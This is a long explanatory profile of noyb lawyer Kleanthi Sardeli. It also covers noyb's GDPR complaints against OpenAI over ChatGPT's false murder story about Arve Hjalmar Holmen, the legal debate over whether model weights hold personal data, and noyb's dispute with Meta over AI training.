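# Kleanthi Sardeli, data protection lawyer at noyb

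## Her training, early career and role at noyb

Kleanthi Sardeli is a data protection lawyer at noyb, a non-profit organisation in Vienna that brings complaints and lawsuits against companies over their use of personal data. Its name is short for "none of your business", and its formal name is the European Center for Digital Rights. It works with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018 and is also in force in Norway.

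Reports about AI mention Sardeli mostly because of the complaint noyb filed against OpenAI in March 2025, after ChatGPT produced a false story in which a Norwegian user had murdered two of his children. She commented on the complaint for noyb, and the Law Society Gazette was among the outlets that quoted her, in *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. She has also spoken for noyb about its complaints against Chinese apps and Pinterest. noyb is also pursuing Meta over AI training, but her part in that action, if she has one, is undocumented.

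### Education and work in Athens

The Legal 500's *Ms Kleanthi Sardeli*, an undated page in a directory of law firms, gives the fullest account of her early career. She received her law degree from the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens in 2019 and then did two traineeships. She helped with research in civil and criminal law at NBG Leasing from December 2019 to August 2020. She then researched public procurement, the rules under which public bodies buy goods and services, at the Stamatis Stamopoulos law office from September 2020 to September 2021.

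She next worked as an associate in the GDPR team of the Athens firm Nicolas Kanellopoulos – Chara Zerva & Associates. This is the first data protection job in her profile, which gives no start date for it. Such teams normally advise companies on how to comply with the law, so a later move to noyb would have meant going from advising companies to challenging them. She belonged to the Athens Bar Association and listed Greek, English and French as her languages.

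She was also studying for a postgraduate degree in "Law and Information and Communication Technologies", which the directory dates 2021–2022 and marks "Current" without naming the university. It was probably the University of Piraeus, because its study guide, *Οδηγός Σπουδών* (2025), lists a master's programme with exactly that name. It is not known whether she finished the degree.

The profile does not mention noyb, and noyb's team page gives only her name and job title. The inference that the Athens associate and the Vienna lawyer are the same person is therefore based on the shared name and field. It is reasonable, and the dates fit, since the last year in the profile is 2022 and noyb first listed her in 2024. No biography or conference programme linking the two careers has been found to confirm it.

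### Joining noyb

noyb has not announced when she arrived, but its publications narrow the date to a period of about ten months. She is absent from the list of legal staff for December 2023 in noyb's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). By 22 October 2024 she was speaking as one of its data protection lawyers in a press release, noyb's *Pinterest pins users' data down* (2024). An earlier traineeship remains possible. noyb takes on law graduates for three to six months at a time, twelve of them in 2023, and leaves their names out of its annual reports.

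Her title has not changed since. She is on the December 2024 staff list in noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and the December 2025 list in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and she was still on the team page in May 2026.

No article, lecture or long interview under her own name has surfaced. Her published words are short statements, such as one accusing Pinterest of secretly tracking users and profiting from their data. noyb puts these statements in its press releases and news outlets reprint them, as Euronews (2024) did with this one and Candid.Technology did in *Noyb sues Pinterest over unlawful tracking*. Such a quotation is good evidence that she spoke for noyb on a case, but weak evidence that she ran the case or wrote the complaint, because noyb's trainees also draft complaints and its accounts of its cases do not identify the lawyers who handled them.

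### The organisation she works for

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, is known for court cases that invalidated two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. He runs the organisation without pay and heads its legal team. A board of three volunteers, including Schrems, sets long-term goals. A general assembly of mostly privacy experts, with a few institutions such as the City of Vienna and the Austrian Chamber of Labour, appoints the board.

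In 2025 noyb had about twenty staff, 5,400 supporting members and 460 pending cases, and it filed 21 new complaints. At the end of that year, Sardeli was one of eight people with the title of data protection lawyer, an average of nearly sixty pending cases each. Many of those cases were waiting on a regulator and probably needed little regular work.

The number of new noyb complaints fell from more than 40 in 2023 to 36 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Part of the reason may be noyb's campaign against the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package of changes to EU digital law. noyb reports that the campaign left fewer resources for other matters. The 2024 report lists almost 400 pending cases, and a later count is 460. The 21 new complaints cannot account for that increase, so the later figure presumably includes appeals and lawsuits or reflects a different way of counting.

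### The rules and the fines

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The information need not be true, which matters a lot for chatbots. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to process the data.

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) to process anyone's data. The best known is consent. noyb's opponents often invoke another, legitimate interest, which lets a controller process data without consent if it has a good reason of its own that people's rights do not outweigh. noyb gives the example of a bank's security cameras. A thief will never consent to being filmed, but the bank may still have a legitimate interest in filming.

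Controllers have other duties whatever their legal basis. The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires them to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct what is wrong. The right of access in Article 15 lets people learn what data a controller holds on them, where the data came from and who receives them. Many noyb cases begin with an access request, because people usually cannot tell what a company has done with their data until they ask.

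Each country has a data protection authority, a regulator that receives complaints and can issue orders and fines. Article 83 sets the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles, of people's rights or of the rules on sending data abroad. For a second group of duties, such as keeping data secure, the maximum is €10 million or 2%.

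Fines are rare, especially ones near the legal maximum. noyb calculated that 1.3% of cases before European authorities end in a fine. Its own legal work has led to fines totalling about €2 billion, much of it from a few very large penalties, including a €1.2 billion fine on Meta in May 2023. Companies have appealed against many of the fines and have not yet paid them.

### How noyb chooses a case

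Some ideas for cases come from supporting members, whistleblowers or the general public, and the legal team finds others itself. To make the most of its small staff's time, noyb looks for large opponents and cases that affect many people, preferably through a practice common to a whole industry. It also wants a high chance of winning, because donations pay for the work and a lost case can leave the law worse for privacy than before.

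noyb relaxes the last condition for what it calls standard-setting cases, where the meaning of the GDPR is in dispute and the aim is a ruling from the EU's highest court or from the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the national authorities sit together. Its enforcement actions are for situations where it considers the law clear and the company simply does not comply. There it wants national authorities to act, and it often files the same complaint in several countries at once.

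noyb also chooses the complainant and country deliberately. It tracks how long each authority takes, what its procedures cost and how much expertise it has. Article 77 lets people complain where they live, where they work or where the breach took place, so the choice of complainant partly determines which regulator receives the case. In its 2023 report, noyb added the rule that a complaint should cover only the part that matters, because many controllers violate almost every article of the GDPR.

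### From complaint to decision

Article 80 of the GDPR allows a non-profit to represent someone whose data a company has processed, and noyb files each complaint on behalf of such a person.

noyb's August 2024 complaint against the Greek supermarket chain AB shows what such a document contains (noyb, 2024). A member of AB's loyalty card scheme had asked for her data. The company sent her contact details and a list of her transactions, but nothing it had inferred from them, and it refused to name the recipients. noyb argued that the Greek authority was competent because the company has its seat and shops in Greece. It alleged an incomplete answer under Article 15(1) and a breach of the transparency principle in Article 5(1)(a). It asked for an investigation and an order to answer the request properly, and suggested a fine of up to 4% of annual turnover. Nothing in noyb's account connects the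 case with Sardeli, although she is a Greek-trained lawyer and joined the legal team that year.

The authority must then investigate and decide within a reasonable time, which in Austria means six months, but cases can take years. By noyb's count, its closed cases at the Greek authority took a year and nine months on average, and those still open had been pending for more than three years.

The procedure is longer when the company has its main European base in another country. The authority that received the complaint passes it to the lead supervisory authority, normally the one in that country. The complaint against OpenAI, for example, went from Norway to Ireland. The lead authority drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board issues a decision that binds them all.

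A complaint about cookie banners, the pop-up notices that ask visitors to accept tracking, went through all of these stages. noyb filed it in Austria on behalf of an individual, against the Flemish public broadcaster VRT. The Austrian authority transferred it to Belgium, where the authority wanted to dismiss it. After the authorities disagreed, the board adopted a binding decision on 28 May 2026, according to its notice on Europrivacy (2026), and overturned the dismissal. The complaint was one of hundreds that noyb had filed about such banners. The Law Society Gazette's *McCann FitzGerald warns on cookies ruling* (2026) reports that one law firm called the outcome "unwelcome news" for businesses.

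Complainants may see little of what happens while a case is pending. Two years after noyb filed the Pinterest complaint in France, the case is still open. According to noyb's log of the proceedings, the French authority refused in May 2025 to let noyb read the authority's letter to the company.

If the authority misses its deadline, or the complainant disagrees with the result, the complainant can go to a national court. noyb has taken regulators to court for doing nothing, including German authorities in 2025 over years of inaction on websites that make visitors pay or accept tracking. A national court can refer questions about the meaning of the GDPR to the Court of Justice of the European Union, so a complaint about one person's data can lead to a ruling for the whole EU.

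### Lawsuits and collective actions

noyb can also skip the regulator and sue a company directly. This usually costs more than a complaint, but the case stays in one court and avoids the transfer between countries. Compensation is another reason to go to court. An authority can fine a company, but a person who wants damages has to claim them before a judge, as the Hellenic DPA, the Greek authority, explains to complainants.

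On 2 December 2024 noyb became a "qualified entity" in Austria and Ireland under a 2020 EU directive, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EU Privacy Watchdog Noyb Primed to Pursue US-Style Class Actions* (2024). It can now also ask a court for an injunction to stop an unlawful practice, or seek damages for thousands or even millions of people in a single case. Only non-profits may bring such actions. noyb has a separate head of collective redress, Ursula Pachl, for this work.

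noyb's first candidate for a collective action is CRIF, an agency that scores the creditworthiness of millions of people in Austria, often from little more than address, age and gender. In 2025, more than 2,400 people gave noyb copies of the data CRIF held on them. A professor of financial mathematics is comparing over 28,000 scores with the donors' real finances to test whether the scores are statistically reliable. noyb will decide whether to sue once that analysis is complete.

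## The complaint against OpenAI over a false murder story

In August 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. ChatGPT answered that he was a father from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. It said that the two boys had died in a pond near their home in December 2020 and that Holmen had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

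The story was false. Holmen is not a public figure, and nobody has accused him of a crime. But his home town is Trondheim, he has three sons, and the age gap in the story is close to a real one in his family. noyb (2025) quoted the whole answer in the complaint it filed for him on 20 March 2025 with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. The published copy has the date of the chat blacked out, so the month comes from the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

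Holmen was afraid that people in his home town might see the answer and believe it. He complained to OpenAI. According to noyb, the company sent him a template reply that did not address his case.

### Where the story came from

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for false statements like this one that a language model presents as fact. Many hallucinations about real people start with a namesake or a misread source. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as having committed crimes he had only written about. noyb searched newspaper archives for a similar explanation but found no murder case connected with Holmen's name, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*.

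noyb has published only a screenshot of the answer and not the full conversation. Holmen had made other searches that day, including one for his brother, and ChatGPT had responded with several other false stories. noyb acknowledged to the BBC that these searches could have influenced the answer about his children. It also told The Decoder that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was switched off and that the false answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but it offered no evidence of the latter. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce it.

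The missing conversation limits what the case can prove. If Holmen had mentioned his family earlier in the chat, ChatGPT could have picked up the true details there. Otherwise they came from the training data or were lucky guesses. A lucky guess is plausible for Trondheim, one of Norway's largest cities, but less so for the three sons. ChatGPT still made a false statement about an identifiable man, which is enough for a complaint about the answer. Showing that the falsehood is stored inside the model would take better evidence.

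### The first complaint against OpenAI

noyb had already complained about a ChatGPT hallucination in April 2024, when it went to the Austrian authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given him the wrong date of birth. He was Max Schrems, noyb's founder, as he confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and the company replied that it could not correct the date. It could block the data when a prompt contained his name, but this would block all information about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI also failed to tell him what data it processed about him, where they came from or who received them. Maartje de Graaf, the noyb lawyer who commented on that complaint, argued that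 a system unable to produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals.

The Austrian authority tried to get the two sides to settle, and in June 2024 OpenAI sent Schrems another reply, which noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not for Austria alone. The Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and it was still pending that December, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

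### Sardeli's argument about disclaimers

Two noyb lawyers commented on Holmen's case in noyb's press release *AI hallucinations* (2025). Joakim Söderberg said that personal data have to be accurate, that users have a right to have false data changed, and that a "tiny disclaimer" is not enough. Sardeli also said that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away", and that companies cannot "hide" false information from users while they "internally still process" it. She added that people can easily suffer reputational damage if hallucinations continue.

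Her first point is well founded. The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) calls for erasing or correcting false data, and a warning does neither. OpenAI states in its terms that output "may not always be accurate", which noyb treats as an admission that the model cannot comply.

However, the duty only requires the company to take reasonable steps, and whether data is inaccurate under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the processing. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT exists to generate plausible text, that no known technique prevents every error, and that a clear warning is part of taking reasonable steps. But people do use ChatGPT to look up facts, including facts about other people, which weakens this argument.

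Canadian regulators have examined the same question under a similar rule. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada conducted its *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) with three provincial authorities. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when it began in 2023. One of its seven issues was whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to make information about individuals accurate enough for its purpose.

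The Insurance Institute's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT probe finds* (2026) reports that the regulators found OpenAI's warnings about errors inadequate, and that until recently the company had not assessed the accuracy of personal information in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has since retired the older models. It also agreed to better explain, within six months, how users can challenge an answer's accuracy, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. The federal commissioner considered the complaint well founded and conditionally resolved.

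These findings do not bind any European authority, but they support Sardeli's view that OpenAI's disclaimer was not enough. They also suggest a milder position than hers, since a regulator that calls a warning inadequate presumably thinks a better one would have helped.

### What OpenAI could correct or erase

Sardeli's second point is correct as a general rule. Storing data counts as processing under the GDPR even if nobody sees it, so hiding a false record does not end the company's duties. Whether the rule helps Holmen depends on where in ChatGPT the false information is. The places to consider are the saved chat, the model, the output filter and the web search.

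The saved chat is ordinary text that OpenAI can delete, and noyb noted in the complaint that it was still on OpenAI's systems. Correcting the chat would make less sense, because it is an accurate record of what ChatGPT produced. But OpenAI by default uses ChatGPT conversations to train later models, so the story could already have entered a training dataset before any deletion.

The model is much harder to correct. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. It has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit. The murder story may not have existed anywhere until ChatGPT generated it, in which case the weights contained at most a tendency to produce such a story after his name. OpenAI could reduce that tendency through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples, but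 it could not test every possible prompt to confirm that the tendency was gone.

noyb argues that Holmen can be certain of complete erasure only if OpenAI retrains the entire model. Even retraining might not be enough. It would remove whatever the old model had learned from text about him, but a new model that had never encountered his name could still invent a story about him.

An output filter blocks certain answers after the model generates them but before they reach the user. Sardeli objects that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. This objection fits Schrems's case better than Holmen's. ChatGPT repeatedly got Schrems's birthday wrong, which suggests a lasting fault in the model, while noyb has published only one answer about Holmen. A filter would also prevent most of the harm that worries Holmen, and noyb accepts that false data may do less damage when nobody sees it.

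An OpenAI spokesperson told Davies, in *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*, that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which the company had since improved with online search. ChatGPT can now look up pages about a person and base its answer on them. noyb confirms that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer.

Search does not alter the model's weights either, so the old answer could in principle come back whenever ChatGPT responds without searching. Search can also introduce new errors, because a page that ChatGPT finds may be wrong, and then only its publisher can correct it. OpenAI also referred users to its Privacy Center, where they can request correction or deletion. It did not say in its statement whether the 2024 answer had broken the law.

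### Whether a model contains personal data

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), a discussion paper meant to encourage debate, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information took the position that a model's weights contain no personal data. If that is right, a company that blocks a false answer has nothing to correct inside the model, and Sardeli's second point fails.

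Its argument starts from how models handle text. Software splits the text into fragments called tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns how likely one token is to follow another in a given context, and it does not keep the original sentences. The authority argued that a fragment such as "ller" does not point to anyone. It contrasted such fragments with the vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses that the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, which point to a person through a particular car or device.

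The Hamburg authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but argued that such attacks take expertise, money and access to the original data for comparison, and may be illegal in Germany. Under the court's case law, a person is not identifiable if the only methods of identifying them are illegal or disproportionately difficult. The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

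The Hamburg authority therefore considers that the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself, but it does apply the GDPR to a chatbot's input and output. In one of its examples, which closely resembles Holmen's case, a person enters their own name and the chatbot gives false information about them. That person can demand access, correction and, where the conditions are met, erasure, at least for the input and output. On this view, Holmen could still complain about the answer, but his request for changes to the model would be hard to justify.

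The weak point in this reasoning is its focus on individual tokens. The single letters in a biography do not refer to anyone either, but the book still contains information about its subject. If a model reliably gives a famous person's correct date of birth without searching the web, that date must be in the weights in some form.

Ireland asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, meaning free of personal data. In December 2024, the board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities have to assess each one separately. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and it can still relate to a person when encoded mathematically.

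Under the board's test, a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training: that somebody extracts the data directly from the model, and that a user obtains it through prompts, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the technology available. A model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. The company must also document its safeguards. If an authority cannot confirm that they worked, it can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

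Two passages in the opinion support Sardeli's argument. The board wrote that people may be able to extract inaccurate as well as accurate personal data from a model, because the model infers the data statistically. It also noted that an output filter may make personal data harder to obtain through prompts but no harder to extract from the model directly, which is close to her distinction between hiding data and no longer processing them.

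The opinion does not settle Holmen's case, though. The board's test concerns people whose data the developer used in training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Holmen is one of them. The board's legal analysis also covers the definition of personal data and the legal basis for using it, but does not specify which steps the accuracy principle requires after a hallucination.

German regulators have not fully agreed since then. In July 2025 the federal authority, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models, stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The Hamburg authority had accepted that this happens in some cases and disputed only the legal conclusion. In *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), the law firm VISCHER proposed a middle position, that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the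 prompts and who can see the output.

### What noyb asked the authority to do

The complaint's only legal ground is the accuracy principle. In its press release, noyb also accused OpenAI of violating the right of access under Article 15, but the complaint does not make that allegation or mention an access request by Holmen. Leaving it out keeps the case simple, in line with noyb's policy of limiting each complaint to the part that matters. However, it also means the authority does not have to rule on whether OpenAI must show Holmen what it holds about him, which could have helped establish where the story came from.

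Sardeli's argument about hidden data is also missing from the complaint's legal grounds, where noyb argued only that the answer was false and that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to prevent it. The complaint names no author.

noyb requested an order to delete the defamatory answer and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. For a private person, an accurate result might simply be that ChatGPT has no information. A fine-tuning order would probably require the authority to decide whether the accuracy principle reaches the model itself or only its answers.

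noyb also asked for a temporary restriction on the processing of Holmen's data during the investigation. The quickest way for OpenAI to comply would probably be to block his name, the kind of measure that Sardeli considers insufficient as a permanent solution. Finally, noyb suggested a fine, without naming an amount, under the provision with the higher of the GDPR's two ceilings.

### Norway or Ireland

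About a third of the complaint concerns which authority should handle it. noyb wanted the case to stay in Norway, so it filed only against the American company OpenAI OpCo and argued that OpenAI makes decisions about the model in the United States. If that is right, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is not a true European headquarters, and the Irish authority has no claim to lead the case.

As evidence, noyb described a shared office in Dublin that opened in September 2023. On LinkedIn, noyb found 22 employees, most of them in sales and customer support. It called the office "probably just a pro forma office" that would let OpenAI benefit from the Irish authority's inaction. It also argued that even if the Irish company shared responsibility for the model, Holmen could choose to complain about the American company alone.

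This was likely to fail, because noyb had already asked the Austrian authority not to treat Ireland as the lead in Schrems's case, and that complaint had gone to Ireland anyway. The Irish authority had also recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024, six months before Holmen's chat.

A later ruling in Rome further weakened noyb's position. Italy's authority had fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT, and noyb had cited the same authority's refusal to defer to Ireland in another investigation. On 18 March 2026 a court annulled the fine because Ireland had taken over as lead authority before the Italians reached their decision, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Italian investigation had begun before Ireland became the lead authority, whereas the events in Holmen's case all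 came afterward. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

Datatilsynet confirmed receipt of Holmen's complaint on the day noyb filed it and sent updates in April and May 2025. noyb heard from the Irish authority, which had become the lead authority, on 30 June 2025. The log on noyb's case page has no later entries, and the page still listed the complaint as pending on 24 November 2026, twenty months after filing.

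Recent publications by Ireland's Data Protection Commission contain no sign of a decision. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, has chapters on transparency, legal basis and children, among other subjects, but none on accuracy. It covers the authority's voluntary consultations with companies and not its handling of complaints, so the omission is little evidence about Holmen's case. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, covers AI agents and the use of private messages for training, but does not mention the complaint or false answers about people.

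## noyb's action against Meta's AI training

No statement, interview or filing links Sardeli by name to noyb's action against Meta's AI training, so the credit belongs to the legal team as a whole. Max Schrems speaks publicly for the action, and every quotation in noyb's statement on its 2025 letter to Meta is his.

noyb and Meta disagree about whether Meta may train AI models on people's Facebook and Instagram posts without asking them first. Meta accepts that the posts are personal data, so it needs a legal basis for training on them, whether or not the finished model contains personal data. It relies on legitimate interest and lets users opt out by objecting. noyb wants Meta to use only the data of people who have opted in.

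### From the first complaints to the 2025 letter

Meta informed the Irish Data Protection Commission of its AI training plans in March 2024, according to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Users learned a few months later that the training would start on 26 June. In early June, noyb complained to 11 national authorities, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. It filed the Norwegian complaint with the Norwegian Consumer Council, whose *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024) accused Meta of deliberately making the opt-out cumbersome through deceptive design and vague wording.

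Meta paused the plan the same month. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits the complaints with prompting the Irish authority to halt it. The authority says it asked for the pause after finding problems while reviewing Meta's plans. A German consumer group had also sent Meta a warning letter. The complaints probably added to the pressure, but they were not the only cause.

During the pause, the Irish authority requested Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board. Meta revised its plan after the opinion and announced in April 2025 that training would start on 27 May. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would train on adults' public posts and comments and their questions to its Meta AI assistant. The plan excluded private messages and the accounts of users under 18, according to The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025).

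On 14 May noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter that also served as a settlement proposal. noyb warned that it could seek an injunction as a qualified entity. It believes an injunction would force Meta to delete any illegally trained model, even if only part of the model's training data was European. Meta replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025).

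### The legitimate interest test

A company that relies on legitimate interest must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Opinion 28/2024 applies this three-part test to AI models in general and leaves the result in each case to the national authorities.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to Meta's plan on 23 May 2025, four days before the start date. It refused an urgent injunction requested by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Judges make only a summary assessment in such proceedings, and Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The ruling covers public posts but not conversations with Meta AI, because the consumer group had limited its request to the posts.

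Showing a lawful interest was the easiest requirement for Meta to meet. A commercial interest can qualify, and the board had accepted that AI training can be such an interest. Meta wanted to build an assistant that could answer questions, help plan a holiday and create text and images, with some knowledge of regional customs. The court found this aim specific enough.

Schrems objects that the EU's highest court has already denied Meta a legitimate interest in targeting users with advertising. But the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) explained in its own letter to Meta that the 2023 ruling rested in particular on what users could reasonably expect. The ruling therefore helps noyb more on the balancing of interests than on whether Meta has an interest at all.

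Necessity means that no less intrusive method would work as well. Meta argued that it needed European posts to reflect the region's "languages, geography and cultural references". The consumer group proposed using anonymised data, artificially generated data or conversations with Meta AI instead. The Cologne court found no sufficiently reliable alternative, at least on the evidence available in urgent proceedings.

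noyb's answer is that OpenAI and the French company Mistral have built better models without access to social media data. This is not a very good comparison, because AI companies commonly collect training data by copying public websites. The court considered that method more intrusive than Meta's, since Meta's safeguards would not apply to it. noyb's other argument is stronger. It says that Meta has so many users that the data of the 10% who might consent would be enough to learn European languages. That would make everyone else's data unnecessary, although noyb offers no technical evidence for the figure.

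### What users could expect

The balancing of interests is the most disputed part of the test. Opinion 28/2024 tells authorities to consider factors such as whether the data were public, how the person is connected to the company, and which privacy settings were available. It also treats an unconditional opt-out before training as a safeguard that can help a company pass the test.

The Cologne court held that people who posted publicly from 26 June 2024 onwards had to expect AI training, because Meta had announced it by then, but found no such expectation for older posts. The Hamburg data protection commissioner, who gave his view at the hearing, preferred 27 May 2025 as the dividing line. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, questioned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* whether training AI is compatible with the social purpose for which people originally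 shared their posts.

The court nevertheless allowed Meta to use the older posts. They were already public and could be found through search engines, and Meta removed some identifying details before training. Users also had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. The legality of training on most of Meta's archive, which goes back to the creation of each account, therefore depends heavily on the opt-out.

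An opt-out only helps people who know about it. In August 2025 noyb published a Gallup Institute survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. According to MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025), 7% supported the use of their data for AI training, 66% opposed it and 27% were unaware of it. The last figure is the most useful to noyb, because the legal test concerns what people expect, not what they want. The 7% is slightly awkward, since noyb thinks 10% would be enough, though a real consent request with clear conditions might get a different response.

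Neither an opt-out nor an opt-in system fully protects people who appear in someone else's posts. If a user leaves a friend's photo public and does not object, the friend cannot keep it out of the training data. Schools, nurseries and clubs cannot object for their accounts. The court recognised that the training data could include photos of children, but considered the effect on each person fairly small because isolated details tend to get lost in a very large dataset. noyb's opt-in system would leave much of this problem in place, since users cannot consent on behalf of their friends.

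### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The Cologne court was certain that Meta's training data would contain such data. An exception covers what people have clearly made public about themselves, but not what others have posted about them.

To get around this, the court relied on a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court that a search engine does not have to check every page for sensitive data in advance. Its duty begins when a person asks it to remove a result. The Cologne judges held that the ban on using other people's sensitive data for AI training likewise takes effect only after a request, provided the company is not looking for such data.

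This is probably the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine can remove a link at any time, but the court accepted that data can only be deleted from a trained model to a limited extent. It also acknowledged that a full trial might require a referral to the EU's highest court. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

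The urgent ruling is final, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) noted. It does not decide how a full trial would end, and it does not bind courts in Austria or Ireland, where noyb is licensed to bring collective actions.

### Users' rights after training

Meta can honour an objection before training by leaving the person's posts out of the dataset, but removing them after training doesn't change the model. noyb complains that Meta accepts objections only if they arrive before training begins. The Irish authority says Meta agreed to keep the objection form available for more than a year, but a late objection would mainly affect future models.

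As in Holmen's case, access and erasure are difficult because nobody can easily look up or delete what a model has retained about one person. At the Cologne hearing, Meta said it would leave deleted data out of later training, and the court concluded that the information would gradually fade. But this does little about the models Meta has already released, such as its Llama models, which anyone can download. As noyb points out, Meta can hardly recall or update a copy on someone else's computer.

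noyb and the Norwegian Consumer Council use these problems to attack the legal basis itself. Under the case law of the EU's highest court, a legitimate interest justifies processing only if the company also meets its other GDPR duties. The Cologne court accepted that principle but did not examine most of those duties closely, because the consumer group had focused on other points. It considered the limits on erasure only as one factor in the balancing. A case built around users' rights would therefore give noyb an argument that the Cologne ruling leaves largely open.

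### The €200 billion estimate

noyb estimates that Meta could owe its European users about €200 billion. It multiplies roughly 400 million monthly users by €500 each for non-material damage, meaning harm such as distress or loss of control over one's data.

The calculation assumes that the training is illegal, that every user suffered damage and that all of them receive the same amount. The 400 million users presumably include people who objected, people without public posts and users under 18, whose accounts Meta says it excludes. The EU's highest court has also ruled that people are entitled to compensation for a GDPR breach only if they show that they suffered some damage, even if it is minor.

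The €500 figure is also uncertain. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 could be appropriate for the mere loss of control over data in a Facebook leak. At that rate, the total would be €40 billion.

Low participation would probably reduce the €200 billion much further. Under the EU directive on collective actions, people who live outside the country where the court sits must join a claim for damages themselves. If 1% of the 400 million did so and each received €500, Meta would owe €2 billion. The €200 billion is therefore best read as a theoretical maximum at €500 per person, and noyb presents it as something that "could" happen.

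### What happened after May 2025

The Irish Data Protection Commission did not stop Meta. It had obtained clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period and filters on the model's training data and output. In its annual report for 2025, the Commission states that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data, so the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) went too far in calling the outcome a "positive decision". The Commission used the same wording for LinkedIn, which also changed its AI training plans after talks with the authority.

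The authority has been stricter with X, Elon Musk's social network. In 2025 it opened a formal inquiry into the use of public posts to train X's Grok models, while the law firm Arthur Cox described its work on Meta as still "ongoing engagement". A formal inquiry can lead to a binding decision and a fine, but talks with a company do not produce a ruling on whether its legal basis is valid.

It is unclear how much European data Meta has used. Taylor Wessing wrote in July 2025 that Meta had been training on it since 27 May. The Irish authority originally expected Meta to report on its safeguards in October 2025. In its annual report, published in 2026, the authority says Meta's report is due once Meta has completed a training run with European data. This suggests that Meta had not finished such a run by then, although it may have started one.

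noyb has not yet taken Meta to court over AI training. The register of collective actions that noyb must publish by law lists an injunction against Meta as "Planned", without a court or a filing date. The action against the credit agency CRIF has moved faster, and noyb filed for an injunction at the Vienna commercial court on 9 June 2026. noyb regards the CRIF case as a test for larger international actions, which may be one reason why Meta has to wait.

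### The Digital Omnibus

A change in the law could weaken noyb's case before it reaches a court. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would add Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI unless another law requires consent or people's rights outweigh the company's interest. Companies would have to limit the data they use, explain the processing more clearly and give people an unconditional right to object.

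The article would still require a balancing of interests, so it would not automatically make Meta's training legal. But it would make noyb's demand for consent harder to defend, because the law would explicitly name legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training and an opt-out as the safeguard. The proposal would also allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in AI training sets under certain conditions, which would give companies a firmer basis than the Cologne court's comparison with search engines.

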